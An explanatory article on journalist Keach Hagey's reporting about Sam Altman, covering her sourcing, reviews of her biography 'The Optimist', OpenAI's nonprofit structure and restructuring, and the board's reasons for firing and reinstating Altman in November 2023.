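# Keach Hagey's reporting on Sam Altman, OpenAI and the 2023 board ouster

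## Who is Keach Hagey, and how did she report the OpenAI story?

Keach Hagey is an American journalist at *The Wall Street Journal* who has covered OpenAI since 2023 and wrote a biography of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. Its stated mission is to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. By 2023 OpenAI included a business worth tens of billions of dollars, but the nonprofit's directors still controlled it and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they fired Altman on a video call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. About 745 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign, and investors pressed for his return. Within a week he had his job back, and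 most of the directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. The ouster, which OpenAI's staff call "the Blip", is the central event in Hagey's reporting.

### From media companies to OpenAI

Hagey covered the media business before she reported on OpenAI. She joined the *Journal* in 2012 after working at Politico, *The National* in Abu Dhabi, CBS News and the *Village Voice*, according to the biographical note Andrew Keen published with an interview on his podcast, Keen On America. At the *Journal*, she covered television and the large companies behind it, including 21st Century Fox, Time Warner and Viacom. She led the team that reported on the power struggle inside Viacom. Her first book, *The King of Content* (2018), follows Sumner Redstone, who controlled Viacom and CBS, through his fight to keep them.

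That was useful training. A reporter on the Redstone story had to work out who held the votes, whom the directors really answered to and which executives were talking to them. The same questions apply to OpenAI, although Altman had no block of voting shares like the one that gave Redstone power. On paper, a board that owed nothing to investors could fire him at any time.

Hagey shared her best-known prizes with colleagues. She belonged to the *Journal* team behind the Facebook Files, a series on how Facebook ignored its own researchers' findings about the harm its products did. According to Medill Magazine's *Emily Glazer (BSJ10) and Deepa Seetharaman (BSJ08)*, the 2021 George Polk Award for Business Reporting went to the reporter Jeff Horwitz and the paper's staff. A colleague's blog post, *We Won a Loeb Award for our Facebook Files Series* (2022), credits Horwitz with leading the team that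 won the Gerald Loeb Award for beat reporting. Horwitz had obtained internal files from a whistleblower, so the series could quote Facebook's own research, whereas Hagey's account of OpenAI depends much more on what people were willing to tell her.

Her main work on the company, in order of publication:

- **Spring 2023**, with Berber Jin: "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader", a profile.
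- **February 2024**, with Asa Fitch: a report on Altman's search for money to expand the world's chip-making.
- **28 March 2025**: an article adapted from her book, on why the board fired Altman.
- **Early May 2025**: a news report that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to free the business from nonprofit control.
- **20 May 2025**: *The Optimist: Sam Altman, OpenAI, and the Race to Invent the Future*, the biography.
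- **28 October 2025**, with Jin: "OpenAI's Promise to Stay in California Helped Clear the Path for Its IPO", on the company's route to selling shares to the public.

### The 2023 profile

Hagey and Jin published their profile of Altman a few months after ChatGPT's release, when he was getting a lot of press coverage. *The New York Times* ran its own profile of him the same weekend, which is why The Profile's *The King of ChatGPT & the AI Crusader* has a double title.

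Hagey and Jin saw contradictions between Altman's stated fears and his company's conduct. He told them that letting profit drive the development of powerful AI was uniquely dangerous, and that he had taken no direct financial stake in OpenAI. Yet under him the nonprofit had added a for-profit arm, accepted billions of dollars from Microsoft and released ChatGPT to the public, which set rivals racing to catch up. The reporters found that people who knew Altman were divided over this. His backers thought his socially minded capitalism made him the right person for the job. Others, including some former subordinates, thought he was too commercial to lead a change of this size.

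Hagey and Jin's profile accurately recorded what Altman told them about his interests. OpenAI had announced the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, in 2021, but Altman's personal ownership of it was not yet public. Hagey later reported that ownership, and Keen's notes on his interview with her list it as a significant cause of the board's distrust.

Ian Haworth, in the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* (2025), treats Hagey's biography as an outgrowth of the earlier article. The prologue supports this reading, since it returns to her first visit to OpenAI's offices during the early excitement over ChatGPT. The ouster came between the article and the book. In the spring of 2023, the gap between Altman's words and his company's behaviour was a matter of opinion among people who knew him. By the end of the year, OpenAI's directors had dismissed him for a lack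 of candour.

### Who talked to her

W. W. Norton, the publisher of Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), has given two figures for the number of interviews behind the book. Its American description, on Linden Tree Books' page for the book, gives more than 250, with Altman's family, friends, teachers, mentors, co-founders, colleagues and investors, as well as companies he had backed. It adds that Hagey spent hours with Altman himself. Norton's British page gives "more than two hundred". The figures are compatible, but neither indicates how many of the interviewees had a part in the ouster, such as the directors who voted on 17 November.

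Altman objected to the book because he thought a biography was "a decade or two premature" and disliked "the warping of history" that follows when a writer credits one person with the work of a company or a movement. According to an online chapter summary, *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, he made the objection at a meeting in New York some time after his reinstatement. His staff had just threatened to walk out of the company over him, which made his case hard to argue. He cooperated anyway. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Is a Visionary With a Trustworthiness Problem* (2025) therefore calls the biography something like "the authorised version", but the reviewer bases the phrase on Hagey's access to Altman and his circle and doesn't suggest that he approved the text.

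Peter Thiel, the investor and a mentor of Altman's, also spoke to Hagey under his own name. He told her that people should treat Altman as "more of a messiah figure", a remark highlighted in the Kirkus review of *The Optimist*. It is harder to tell whether the people who set the ouster in motion spoke to her. In Transformer's *Book Review* (2025), Shakeel Hashim relays a complaint about Altman's management by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The book presents the complaint as something Murati told Helen Toner, one of the directors, so a reader cannot tell whether Hagey heard it from Murati, from Toner, or from someone one of them had confided in.

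Anonymous sourcing usually has this drawback, but it affects some of Hagey's claims more than others. Corporate filings can show who owned a venture fund, and the board's announcement and the staff letter are public. Other claims concern private conversations or states of mind, which are harder to check. Hagey writes that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, "was terrified" that Altman would learn who was talking to the board. Only Sutskever could know that first-hand, and the book came out before the sworn testimony, when nobody outside her circle of sources could test the claim. Descriptions of groups raise a similar problem. When Hagey reports that "much of the senior management" at Altman's first company complained about his honesty, readers learn roughly how widespread the complaint was, but they cannot judge what any one manager stood to gain from making it.

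An interview Hagey gave to Keen On America on 6 May 2025, the day after OpenAI gave up its conversion plan, suggests that she keeps what she has established separate from what she suspects, though a spoken interview is only modest evidence of how she reported her book. Keen asked whether Donald Trump had played any part in OpenAI's decision. Hagey answered that she had no reporting that he was directly involved, and would go no further. Keen also brought up what OpenAI was privately discussing with SoftBank, the Japanese investor whose next $30 billion had depended on the conversion, and she said she did not know yet. When he asked her to guess at Altman's pitch to SoftBank, she inferred it from what Altman had said publicly the day before.

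### How the book is built

*The Optimist* runs to 384 pages and is mostly chronological, but its prologue opens in November 2023, at a dinner in Los Angeles where Thiel warns Altman that apocalyptic thinking about AI has taken hold inside OpenAI. Altman believes he has the dissenters under control, but the board is already moving against him. Hagey uses the scene to introduce Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and the wider intellectual movement that shaped OpenAI's founding. According to the online summary, she also argues here that the deeper problem was how much informal power Altman had gathered in a company designed to prevent that, and she warns against mistaking the firing for an abstract quarrel about AI safety.

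The story then goes back to Chicago in 1983, before Altman's birth, and moves forward through his childhood in St. Louis, his location-sharing startup Loopt, his years running the startup accelerator Y Combinator, the founding of OpenAI, the break with Musk and the ouster. Hashim values it as a short history of two decades of the technology industry as well as a biography of Altman.

The order matters to the argument because readers reach November 2023 already knowing that senior staff at Loopt asked their board to replace Altman and that partners at Y Combinator lost patience with his outside projects. Hashim finds the consistency of Altman's character over decades the most striking thing in the book. But a biographer who knows how the story ends will tend to pick out early episodes that resemble the ending. The Loopt complaints are strong evidence of a pattern only if such complaints were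 unusual at young startups with inexperienced founders.

### What reviewers made of it

Most reviews of *The Optimist* were favourable. In *The New York Times Book Review*, the legal scholar Tim Wu called the book "excellent and deeply reported" and admired how Hagey shows Altman outmanoeuvring Musk, his early patron. Kirkus gave it a starred review. Publishers Weekly praised its "crackerjack reporting" and said it set a high bar for later biographers. In a review extracted on Book Marks, James Ball of *The Guardian* called it skilful and "profoundly human". He described Altman as "the great enigma at its core", a man who seems to mean well but whom others regularly accuse of manipulation.

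Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of AI, also found Altman enigmatic. In *On Sam Altman* (2025), he held it against the book that Altman seemed "opaque and distant" throughout. He was unsure whether to blame the man or the biographer, but leaned towards the biographer because the supporting characters seemed just as remote. He also saw little that was new for anyone who had followed the field. His most serious complaint was that Hagey does not explain why Altman went largely quiet about the possibility of an AI catastrophe after the ouster. This is a real omission, given that Hagey had hours of Altman's time. Until the ouster Altman had spoken openly about the possibility, and in 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. Häggström wanted to know whether Altman had since seen reassuring evidence or had merely concluded that such talk was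 bad for business.

Haworth thought the book was impeccably detailed and very well researched, but he came to agree with Altman that it was too early to write it. It struck him as a longer version of a good newspaper profile, timed to take advantage of a boom. He was also tired of some of its stock elements, such as the formative childhood computer, the departure from Stanford and the sense of sacred mission.

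None of these critics accuses Hagey of flattery, and both Wu and The Economist's reviewer say the book is not a hagiography. Hagey depended on Altman's time, which gave her reasons to be gentle with him, but the reviews suggest she was not gentle in the facts she reported. The book includes the complaints at Loopt, the trouble at Y Combinator, the ownership of the startup fund and the accusations by Altman's own lieutenants, and it left Hashim with a picture of Altman as habitually dishonest. The Publishers Weekly critic notes that Hagey also reports that Altman "mostly equivocated" when she confronted him with OpenAI's part in starting the AI "arms race" it had hoped to avoid.

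The critics do find Hagey soft in how she interprets the facts. Hashim thinks she is "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word". His example is the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Altman said he had not known of the provision. Karen Hao, whose rival book *Empire of AI* appeared on the same day without help from OpenAI, treats that claim as another lie. The Economist's reviewer goes further than Hashim and complains that Hagey "explains away" some of Altman's behaviour as dislike of conflict and Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast.

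That explanation can be traced to one of Hagey's sources, a partner at Y Combinator. Hashim quotes the partner defending Altman to Hagey as a moral man, but one who avoids conflict, communicates poorly and sometimes moves so quickly "that he breaks trust". The Economist's reviewer attributes nearly the same reading to Hagey herself. Friendly sources who cooperated with her may have shaped the book by supplying an interpretation along with their anecdotes, and no reviewer could say what they left out. The directors who fired Altman had looked at much of the same conduct and seen "a pattern of deliberate deception", in the words Keen's notes attribute to them.

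## How does Hagey explain Altman's rise and OpenAI's unusual structure?

Hagey thinks Altman rose because he is an extraordinary salesman. According to the notes to a spring 2025 interview on Keen On America, persuasion is his greatest skill and won him investors and talented recruits. Her book also shows colleagues repeatedly losing trust in him while richer and more powerful people stood by him. OpenAI's structure gave such backers much less influence.

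### Loopt and Y Combinator

Altman dropped out of Stanford to build the location-sharing app Loopt. In 2005 it joined the first batch of startups at Y Combinator, which gives young companies small sums and advice in exchange for shares. In an interview summarised on the podcast platform Audioboom, Hagey describes Altman winning over investors, and even Steve Jobs, with his storytelling. The app never attracted a large audience, and in 2012 the prepaid-card company Green Dot bought Loopt for about $43 million.

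Senior employees twice asked Loopt's board to replace Altman, but the company's investors kept him on both times. Reviewers of Hagey's book give different reasons for the requests. The Economist's reviewer mentions his habit of pursuing his own ideas without telling colleagues, and Transformer's mentions untrue statements. The Publishers Weekly critic, summarising Hagey, gives a much more serious reason, saying he nearly lost his job over allegations that in 2009 he had helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code.

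Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, was Altman's most important patron. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that he had hung around the accelerator during his Loopt years because its office was close to his, and that Graham suggested he come there once Loopt had a buyer. Graham had said that if you parachuted Altman onto an island of cannibals, he would be king within five years. In 2014 Graham and his partner, Jessica Livingston, made Altman, then 28, president of Y Combinator, which gave him influence over a large share of Silicon Valley's new companies.

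How Altman left Y Combinator in 2019 is disputed. According to The Economist's review, Hagey writes that Livingston fired him because he was spending his time on OpenAI. He had also used Y Combinator equity to help attract people to OpenAI, which some partners saw as a possible conflict of interest. Transformer's review says Livingston was so hurt that she did not speak to him for years. Graham publicly denied in May 2024 that anyone had fired Altman. He said Livingston had told Altman to choose between the two jobs, and that they would have been happy for him to choose Y Combinator.

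In both versions, Livingston forced the issue because Altman was trying to run two organisations. They differ mainly on whether he had a real choice. Hagey was less precise in conversation than her book appears to be. When Andrew Keen asked her on Keen On America whether Graham had thrown Altman out, she answered "Yes, a little bit" and then described "a general mutiny" over his side projects. Livingston later welcomed Altman to her podcast, The Social Radars, as "a very special guest", so the estrangement evidently ended.

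Hagey and three *Journal* colleagues had described the pattern in December 2023, a month after the ouster, in "Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets". They reported that Altman had lost the confidence of senior people at Loopt, Y Combinator and OpenAI, and had emerged from each crisis in a stronger position with the help of influential friends. They also reported that when he was leaving Y Combinator, he announced on its website that he would become chairman, although the partners had never agreed to this. Y Combinator later removed the announcement.

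The complaints are more persuasive together because they came from people in different organisations who had little reason to coordinate. But most of them talked to the *Journal* after OpenAI's board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, which may have affected how they remembered him. The press had hinted at the Loopt revolt in 2014, so at least that story was not made up to fit the ouster.

### Musk's money and the fight for control

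Elon Musk's fear of Google gave Altman an opportunity. Google had bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Musk worried that a single company would control the most powerful technology ever built. Kirkus Reviews highlights a scene in Hagey's book where an AI developer tells Musk that he is working on superintelligent AI, "the most important thing in the world". Altman proposed a rival laboratory that would develop AGI for everyone's benefit. He recruited Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google.

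OpenAI opened in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Peter Thiel and others, but the charity never collected anything close to that in donations. OpenAI later said that Musk had given it less than $45 million. Tim Wu, reviewing Hagey, reads her account as a story of Altman "leveraging Musk's paranoia into enormous sums of money", a phrase that overstates the sums.

By 2017 the founders knew donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. They discussed adding a for-profit company, then fought over who would run it. According to another Audioboom summary of Hagey's account, Musk tried to take control or merge OpenAI with Tesla. The Publishers Weekly critic reports that Altman beat him by persuading board members that Musk would be too difficult to work with. Musk left the board in February 2018.

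Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 support the outline of this account. In one, Musk endorsed attaching the laboratory to Tesla as a source of cash. Altman's private remarks about Musk are harder to check, and both men had strong reasons to shape the story, because Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Hagey told Keen that it is "always important to note" that this accusation comes from a competitor.

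### How a charity came to control a business

OpenAI still needed a great deal of money after Musk left, and in 2019 Altman and his colleagues devised a way to raise it without giving investors control. The arrangement had several parts:

1. **The charity stayed on top.** Its directors chose their own successors. They had a legal duty to the charity's mission.
2. **A capped-profit company sat beneath it.** This company could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees, but the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the charity.
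3. **Investors accepted that the mission came first.** The company's agreement with them warned that it might never make a profit, and advised them to think of the investment as something like a donation.
4. **Microsoft supplied most of the money.** It invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion in all by early 2023. It received a share of future profits and the right to use OpenAI's technology, but no seat on the board.

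OpenAI's charity had no shareholders who could replace the directors, so Altman could not appeal to them if he lost the board's confidence, as the chief executive of an ordinary company can. He was a director, but he had only one vote, and in November 2023 any four of the six directors could dismiss him. They did not have to show that this was good for investors, or even for the business, as long as they believed it served the mission.

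The investors who had protected Altman at Loopt therefore had no formal power to protect him at OpenAI, but they had considerable informal power. Fortune (2023) quoted the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who wrote during the ouster that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none. "But they have the money", he added, and he asked what the point of controlling OpenAI would be if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft. Hagey similarly told Keen that the two halves of the company were bound to collide at some point, and that the collision "nearly destroyed the company".

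### Anthropic and ChatGPT

The structure was under strain well before 2023. Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research, and his sister Daniela left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. People at OpenAI call this "the divorce". The Economist's reviewer concludes from Hagey's book and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* that Altman had alienated researchers who cared most about safety.

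There may have been an attempt to remove Altman then too. Willison (2023), in *22nd November 2023*, pointed to a *New York Times* report, based on three people, that Amodei and other researchers had asked the board to push Altman out before Amodei left to form Anthropic. If so, OpenAI's directors had heard a serious complaint about their chief executive roughly three years before they acted on one. Amodei has described his departure more mildly, saying it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own.

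OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", and within about two months it had roughly 100 million users. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and Google hurried out a competitor. Hagey finds this ironic, because OpenAI's 2018 charter had warned against AGI development becoming a race with no time for safety precautions.

In the interview summarised on Audioboom, she also says that Altman's shift from regulating AI to making money from it set off the conflict with the board that led to his ouster. The dates don't fit a simple shift, because OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023, three months before Altman asked Congress to regulate the industry. The profile she wrote with Berber Jin that spring had shown him making money from AI and calling for rules at the same time.

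### Abundance, Thiel and regulation

The optimism in Hagey's title is Altman's belief that AGI will make intelligence and energy cheap enough to give everyone a good life. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", he predicted that AI would do more and more of the world's work, which would push down prices and shift wealth from workers to the owners of companies and land. He proposed taxing companies and land and paying every adult a yearly dividend. He had already started a large study of basic income through Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm, from which OpenAI also grew. Hagey told Keen that Altman treats a nonprofit as a place for "pet projects".

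Thiel, a mentor since Altman's Loopt years, helped shape this outlook. He has argued for years that progress outside computing stalled in the 1970s and that investors should back harder technologies. He also supplied most of the money for the venture fund Altman started after selling Loopt. Ian Haworth's review in the Free Beacon uses Thiel's phrase "black-pilled and Luddite" to describe people who fear AI, and contrasts them with Altman, whom it describes as believing AI will free people from present burdens.

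According to Transformer's review, Hagey reports that at the start of college Altman wrote a list of what he wanted to work on, with AI first, nuclear energy second and education third. If the list is accurate, Thiel gave him money and an argument for interests he already had, which makes Thiel's influence easy to overstate.

Altman also talked about the dangers of AI. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI models. That spring and summer he visited more than 20 cities around the world, meeting national leaders and calling for international oversight. But in London he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

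Hagey had seen him do something similar at Loopt. The app tracked people's locations, which worried privacy campaigners, and Transformer's review quotes her description of Altman "running straight at" their concerns. He talked up the dangers to present Loopt as the careful company, then went to Washington and offered to help lawmakers write the rules. This is some of the book's best evidence for the continuity she sees in him, because it concerns public conduct and doesn't depend on the memories of aggrieved colleagues. It doesn't prove that he was insincere on either occasion, since a founder who really worried about privacy or AI could have behaved the same way.

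Altman's later conduct is harder to reconcile with his 2023 testimony. In May 2025 he told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful AI. In OpenAI's early days, he often talked about some democratic process for deciding what kind of AI to build, but Hagey told Keen that "he doesn't really talk about that much anymore".

### Outside interests and the $7 trillion plan

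Altman kept investing while he ran OpenAI, and many of his largest investments would gain value if the future he predicted arrived. He co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes so they can prove they are human when AI can imitate anyone. He put $375 million into Helion, which is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, and chaired Oklo, which designs small fission reactors. AI data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, so OpenAI's growth could make both energy companies more valuable.

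In June 2024 Hagey, Jin and Tom Dotan reported in the *Journal* that Altman had holdings in more than 400 companies, worth at least $2.8 billion, and that some of these companies did business with OpenAI or its partners. Like his ownership of the Startup Fund, these holdings complicated his frequent statement that he had no equity in OpenAI, because he could still gain from its decisions. OpenAI's chair replied that Altman had been open about his investments and had followed the company's conflict-of-interest rules.

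The most ambitious project Hagey uncovered was for computer chips. In January 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024) described a plan to raise billions of dollars for chip factories. On 8 February, Hagey and Asa Fitch reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates government, about a project to expand the world's supply of chips and the power to run them. The project might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to one unnamed person they cited. Fortune (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was about 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

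Hagey and Fitch had solid details about the meetings. The Decoder lists the people involved as US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan of the Emirates, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son, and representatives of chipmakers including TSMC of Taiwan. OpenAI confirmed "productive discussions" about chips, energy and data centres, but gave no figure. The dispute was over the trillions, a figure The Information rejected in the headline *No, Sam Altman Isn’t Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips*.

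According to TechSpot's summary of a *New York Times* investigation that September, Altman told TSMC executives in Taiwan that his vision would take $7 trillion and 36 new chip plants and data centres over several years. One executive found the idea so absurd that he called Altman a "podcasting bro". An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Times* that the company had never pursued investment plans in the trillions, but she allowed that the total might reach that level over several decades, according to Heise's *Sam Altman wanted 36 new chip factories from TSMC and others*. Altman probably did use the number, as an estimate of what an entire industry would have to spend. Hagey and Fitch were right about his ambition, but anyone who thought OpenAI was about to raise that much for itself misunderstood the figure.

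Altman changed the plan after chipmakers resisted it and American officials objected to advanced factories in the Gulf, partly because they feared Chinese influence there. He turned to building data centres, first in the United States, and to buying chips from existing suppliers. By the time of Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* in October 2025, he had announced deals with Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle. A month later, when OpenAI still owned no chip factories, he put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a fifth of the figure that had drawn ridicule.

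### Was the structure unstable?

Spending on this scale made OpenAI's structure a practical problem. On 5 May 2025, pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware led Altman to drop his conversion plan. Hagey told Keen the next day that the "unstable structure" remained, now with far more money at stake. She expected OpenAI to find it "a lot harder" to raise funds, because investors want some say over how their money is used. She thought they might prefer Anthropic or Musk's xAI, which she described as having normal structures, and that OpenAI might even run out of money and need a buyer. The best outcome she could imagine was OpenAI selling shares to the public "before completely imploding".

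OpenAI completed a more modest restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a social purpose against profit. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

| | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The charity's board | The foundation, by appointing the corporation's directors |
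| What investors hold | Rights to a capped share of profits | Ordinary shares with no cap |
| Microsoft's position | Profit share, no board seat | About 27 percent of the shares |
| The charity's financial interest | Everything above the caps | About 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough |

Hagey's prediction about money was wrong, at least for the year that followed. SoftBank paid the rest of its commitment by the end of 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in the spring of 2025 to $500 billion in an employee share sale that October, and to $852 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026. One reason is that the restructuring removed the cap on profits. Hagey had mentioned this change in the same interview but thought it was less valuable to investors than control. She also overestimated how much investors would mind an unusual structure.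 They have given Anthropic tens of billions of dollars even though a trust whose members own no shares can choose most of its directors.

Her point about instability is harder to dismiss. The foundation's directors can still remove the people who run the business, and investors still cannot stop them. But nearly all of those directors, including Altman, also sit on the corporation's board. Hagey thought this left him in charge, and she told Keen that OpenAI needed him to keep raising money as it had. If she is right, the directors could not remove him now without putting that fundraising at risk, just as they could not in 2023.

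## Why, in Hagey's account, did the board fire Altman and then take him back?

In Hagey's account, four directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them. They had caught him in several apparent untruths over the previous year, and in the autumn of 2023 two of his lieutenants brought them evidence of many more. They took him back because they kept that evidence to themselves and almost the whole company turned against them.

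### What the Journal knew at first

The *Journal* published its first long reconstruction, *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI* (2023), while the two sides were still negotiating. Hagey, Deepa Seetharaman and Berber Jin spoke to more than a dozen insiders and people around the company. People who knew the board's thinking said the directors had lost trust in Altman gradually, with no single decisive incident. The directors were double-checking nearly everything he told them, and they also worried about his growing list of outside AI ventures. But the reporters had no example of a lie, because the directors would not give one even to OpenAI's executives.

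In the final episode of *Artificial* (2024), The Wall Street Journal's podcast series on OpenAI, Seetharaman compared the board's grievances to paper cuts, none of them fatal alone. By January 2024, she and her colleagues had also learned that Ilya Sutskever had brought the directors a list of about 20 incidents in which Altman had allegedly misled executives. A group of senior executives had separately complained that Altman set people against each other. The reporters did not know what was on Sutskever's list, and they did not name the executives.

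Hagey filled in many of these gaps on 28 March 2025 with "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI", the article adapted from her book. It identified Mira Murati as a main source of the board's evidence and described specific incidents. Hagey based the article on interviews with "dozens of people who lived through" the events, according to a passage that the blogger lennxa quotes in *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*.

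### What the directors discovered themselves

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left that year and nobody replaced them. The six who remained were Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and three outsiders. The outsiders were Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

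Hagey described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" in a podcast interview summarised in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*. Altman rejected other directors' candidates and proposed his own friends. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of the excerpt, Toner and McCauley felt they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky OpenAI's models were. They wanted an AI safety expert to join them. One candidate was Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members prioritise catastrophic risk from AI.

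During this stalemate the outside directors had four reasons to doubt what Altman was telling them.

**ChatGPT.** OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Toner had already said in a podcast interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She presumably meant the outside directors, since Sutskever, Brockman and Altman were also on the board. This is the weakest of the complaints. Commenters in an online discussion of the interview, *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): We learned about ChatGPT*, pointed out that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a minor research preview. Developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022, so Altman may not have thought the launch worth mentioning.

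That winter Altman told the board that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. This joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel was meant to approve new models and features before release. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had approved only one. This is a stronger complaint because she could check a specific statement against a written record, although the record doesn't establish whether Altman lied or made a mistake.

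Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. According to TBPN Digest, Altman and Brockman did not mention this during a six-hour board meeting, and an outside director heard about it in the hallway afterwards. Because Microsoft had skipped the review, the complaint against Altman was that he didn't tell the board, which holds only if he knew about the breach by the time of the meeting.

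In the summer of 2023, a director overheard talk of the OpenAI Startup Fund at a dinner party. The board then learned that Altman personally owned the $175 million venture fund, which it had thought was part of OpenAI. Executives first said his ownership was a temporary tax arrangement, and later that it had been the quickest way to set up the fund. Altman took no management fees or share of the profits, so he may have gained nothing from it. But Toner said Altman had constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

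### What Sutskever and Murati told them

In late September 2023 Sutskever emailed Toner to ask for a call, which was unusual because the two rarely spoke outside board meetings. He hesitated on the phone and then gave her a hint, which lennxa quotes from the excerpt: "You should talk to Mira more."

Murati told Toner that Altman's management had caused years of trouble. Brockman officially reported to her but went straight to Altman whenever he and Murati disagreed. When she raised this with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings for weeks, until she told him she did not plan to share her feedback with the board. To the directors, it looked as if he was cutting off one of the few people who could tell them how the company was run, though an executive might reasonably want a witness in a dispute with a subordinate.

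Sutskever had his own grievance against Altman, who had separately promised him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, control of OpenAI's research direction. In *OpenAI #12*, a long commentary published within days of the excerpt, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the confusion lost OpenAI months of work and led Sutskever to start looking for a way to replace Altman. Hagey reports that Sutskever had been waiting until the make-up of the board would allow it. Sutskever already wanted Altman gone when he collected his evidence, though that doesn't make the evidence false. Pachocki resigned in support of Altman on the night of the firing.

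Over the next few weeks, Sutskever and Murati spoke to each of the outside directors and sent them PDFs in Gmail messages set to expire. The PDFs described dozens of alleged lies and other misconduct, many supported by screenshots from Murati's Slack account. The longest was the Sutskever memo, which he later testified ran to 52 pages.

One of the screenshots concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model. Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal department thought the new version did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying that. Mowshowitz thinks skipping the review was defensible but misreporting the lawyer's opinion was unacceptable.

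The most serious allegation was that Altman had lied to one board member about what another had said. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner had co-written and published in October, praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot while ChatGPT's release was spurring rivals to cut corners. Altman told Toner she had harmed OpenAI. Then, according to Hagey, he told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had not said. Hagey calls the claim a "particularly egregious lie", which the directors discovered only because they were talking to each other every day.

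Mowshowitz thinks this alone was enough to justify firing Altman. A chief executive who misquotes one director to another to remove a third is interfering with the people meant to supervise him. But the directors relied on Sutskever's account of what Altman had said. The incident also came too late to explain why they turned against Altman, since Toner said it happened in late October, when they were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. It probably persuaded them that the earlier incidents had not been accidents.

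Toner admitted that Altman could offer an innocent explanation for any single case. The board's argument depended on the number of cases, so their sources matter. Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals herself, while the later material came largely through Murati and Sutskever. Mowshowitz presumes that Murati was also a source for Hagey's article. If he is right, the close match between the article and the board's case is weaker corroboration, because both rest partly on her word.

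### Why the board lost

On 16 November Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever voted on a video call to fire Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They were so nervous that the others told Sutskever they had worried he might be a spy testing their loyalty, according to Al-Sibai in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. They agreed to act quickly because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he heard about the plan. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

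The directors' plan depended on Murati. They made her interim chief executive and expected her to reassure employees while they looked for a permanent one. But they felt they could not reveal that she had given them "some of the most detailed evidence of Altman's management failings" (excerpt quoted in Reece, 2025). The source they were protecting therefore had to defend their decision, which she could hardly do without explaining her own part in it. Mowshowitz points out that the need to shield Murati from her colleagues does not explain why the directors did not give Murati herself their reasons for firing Altman.

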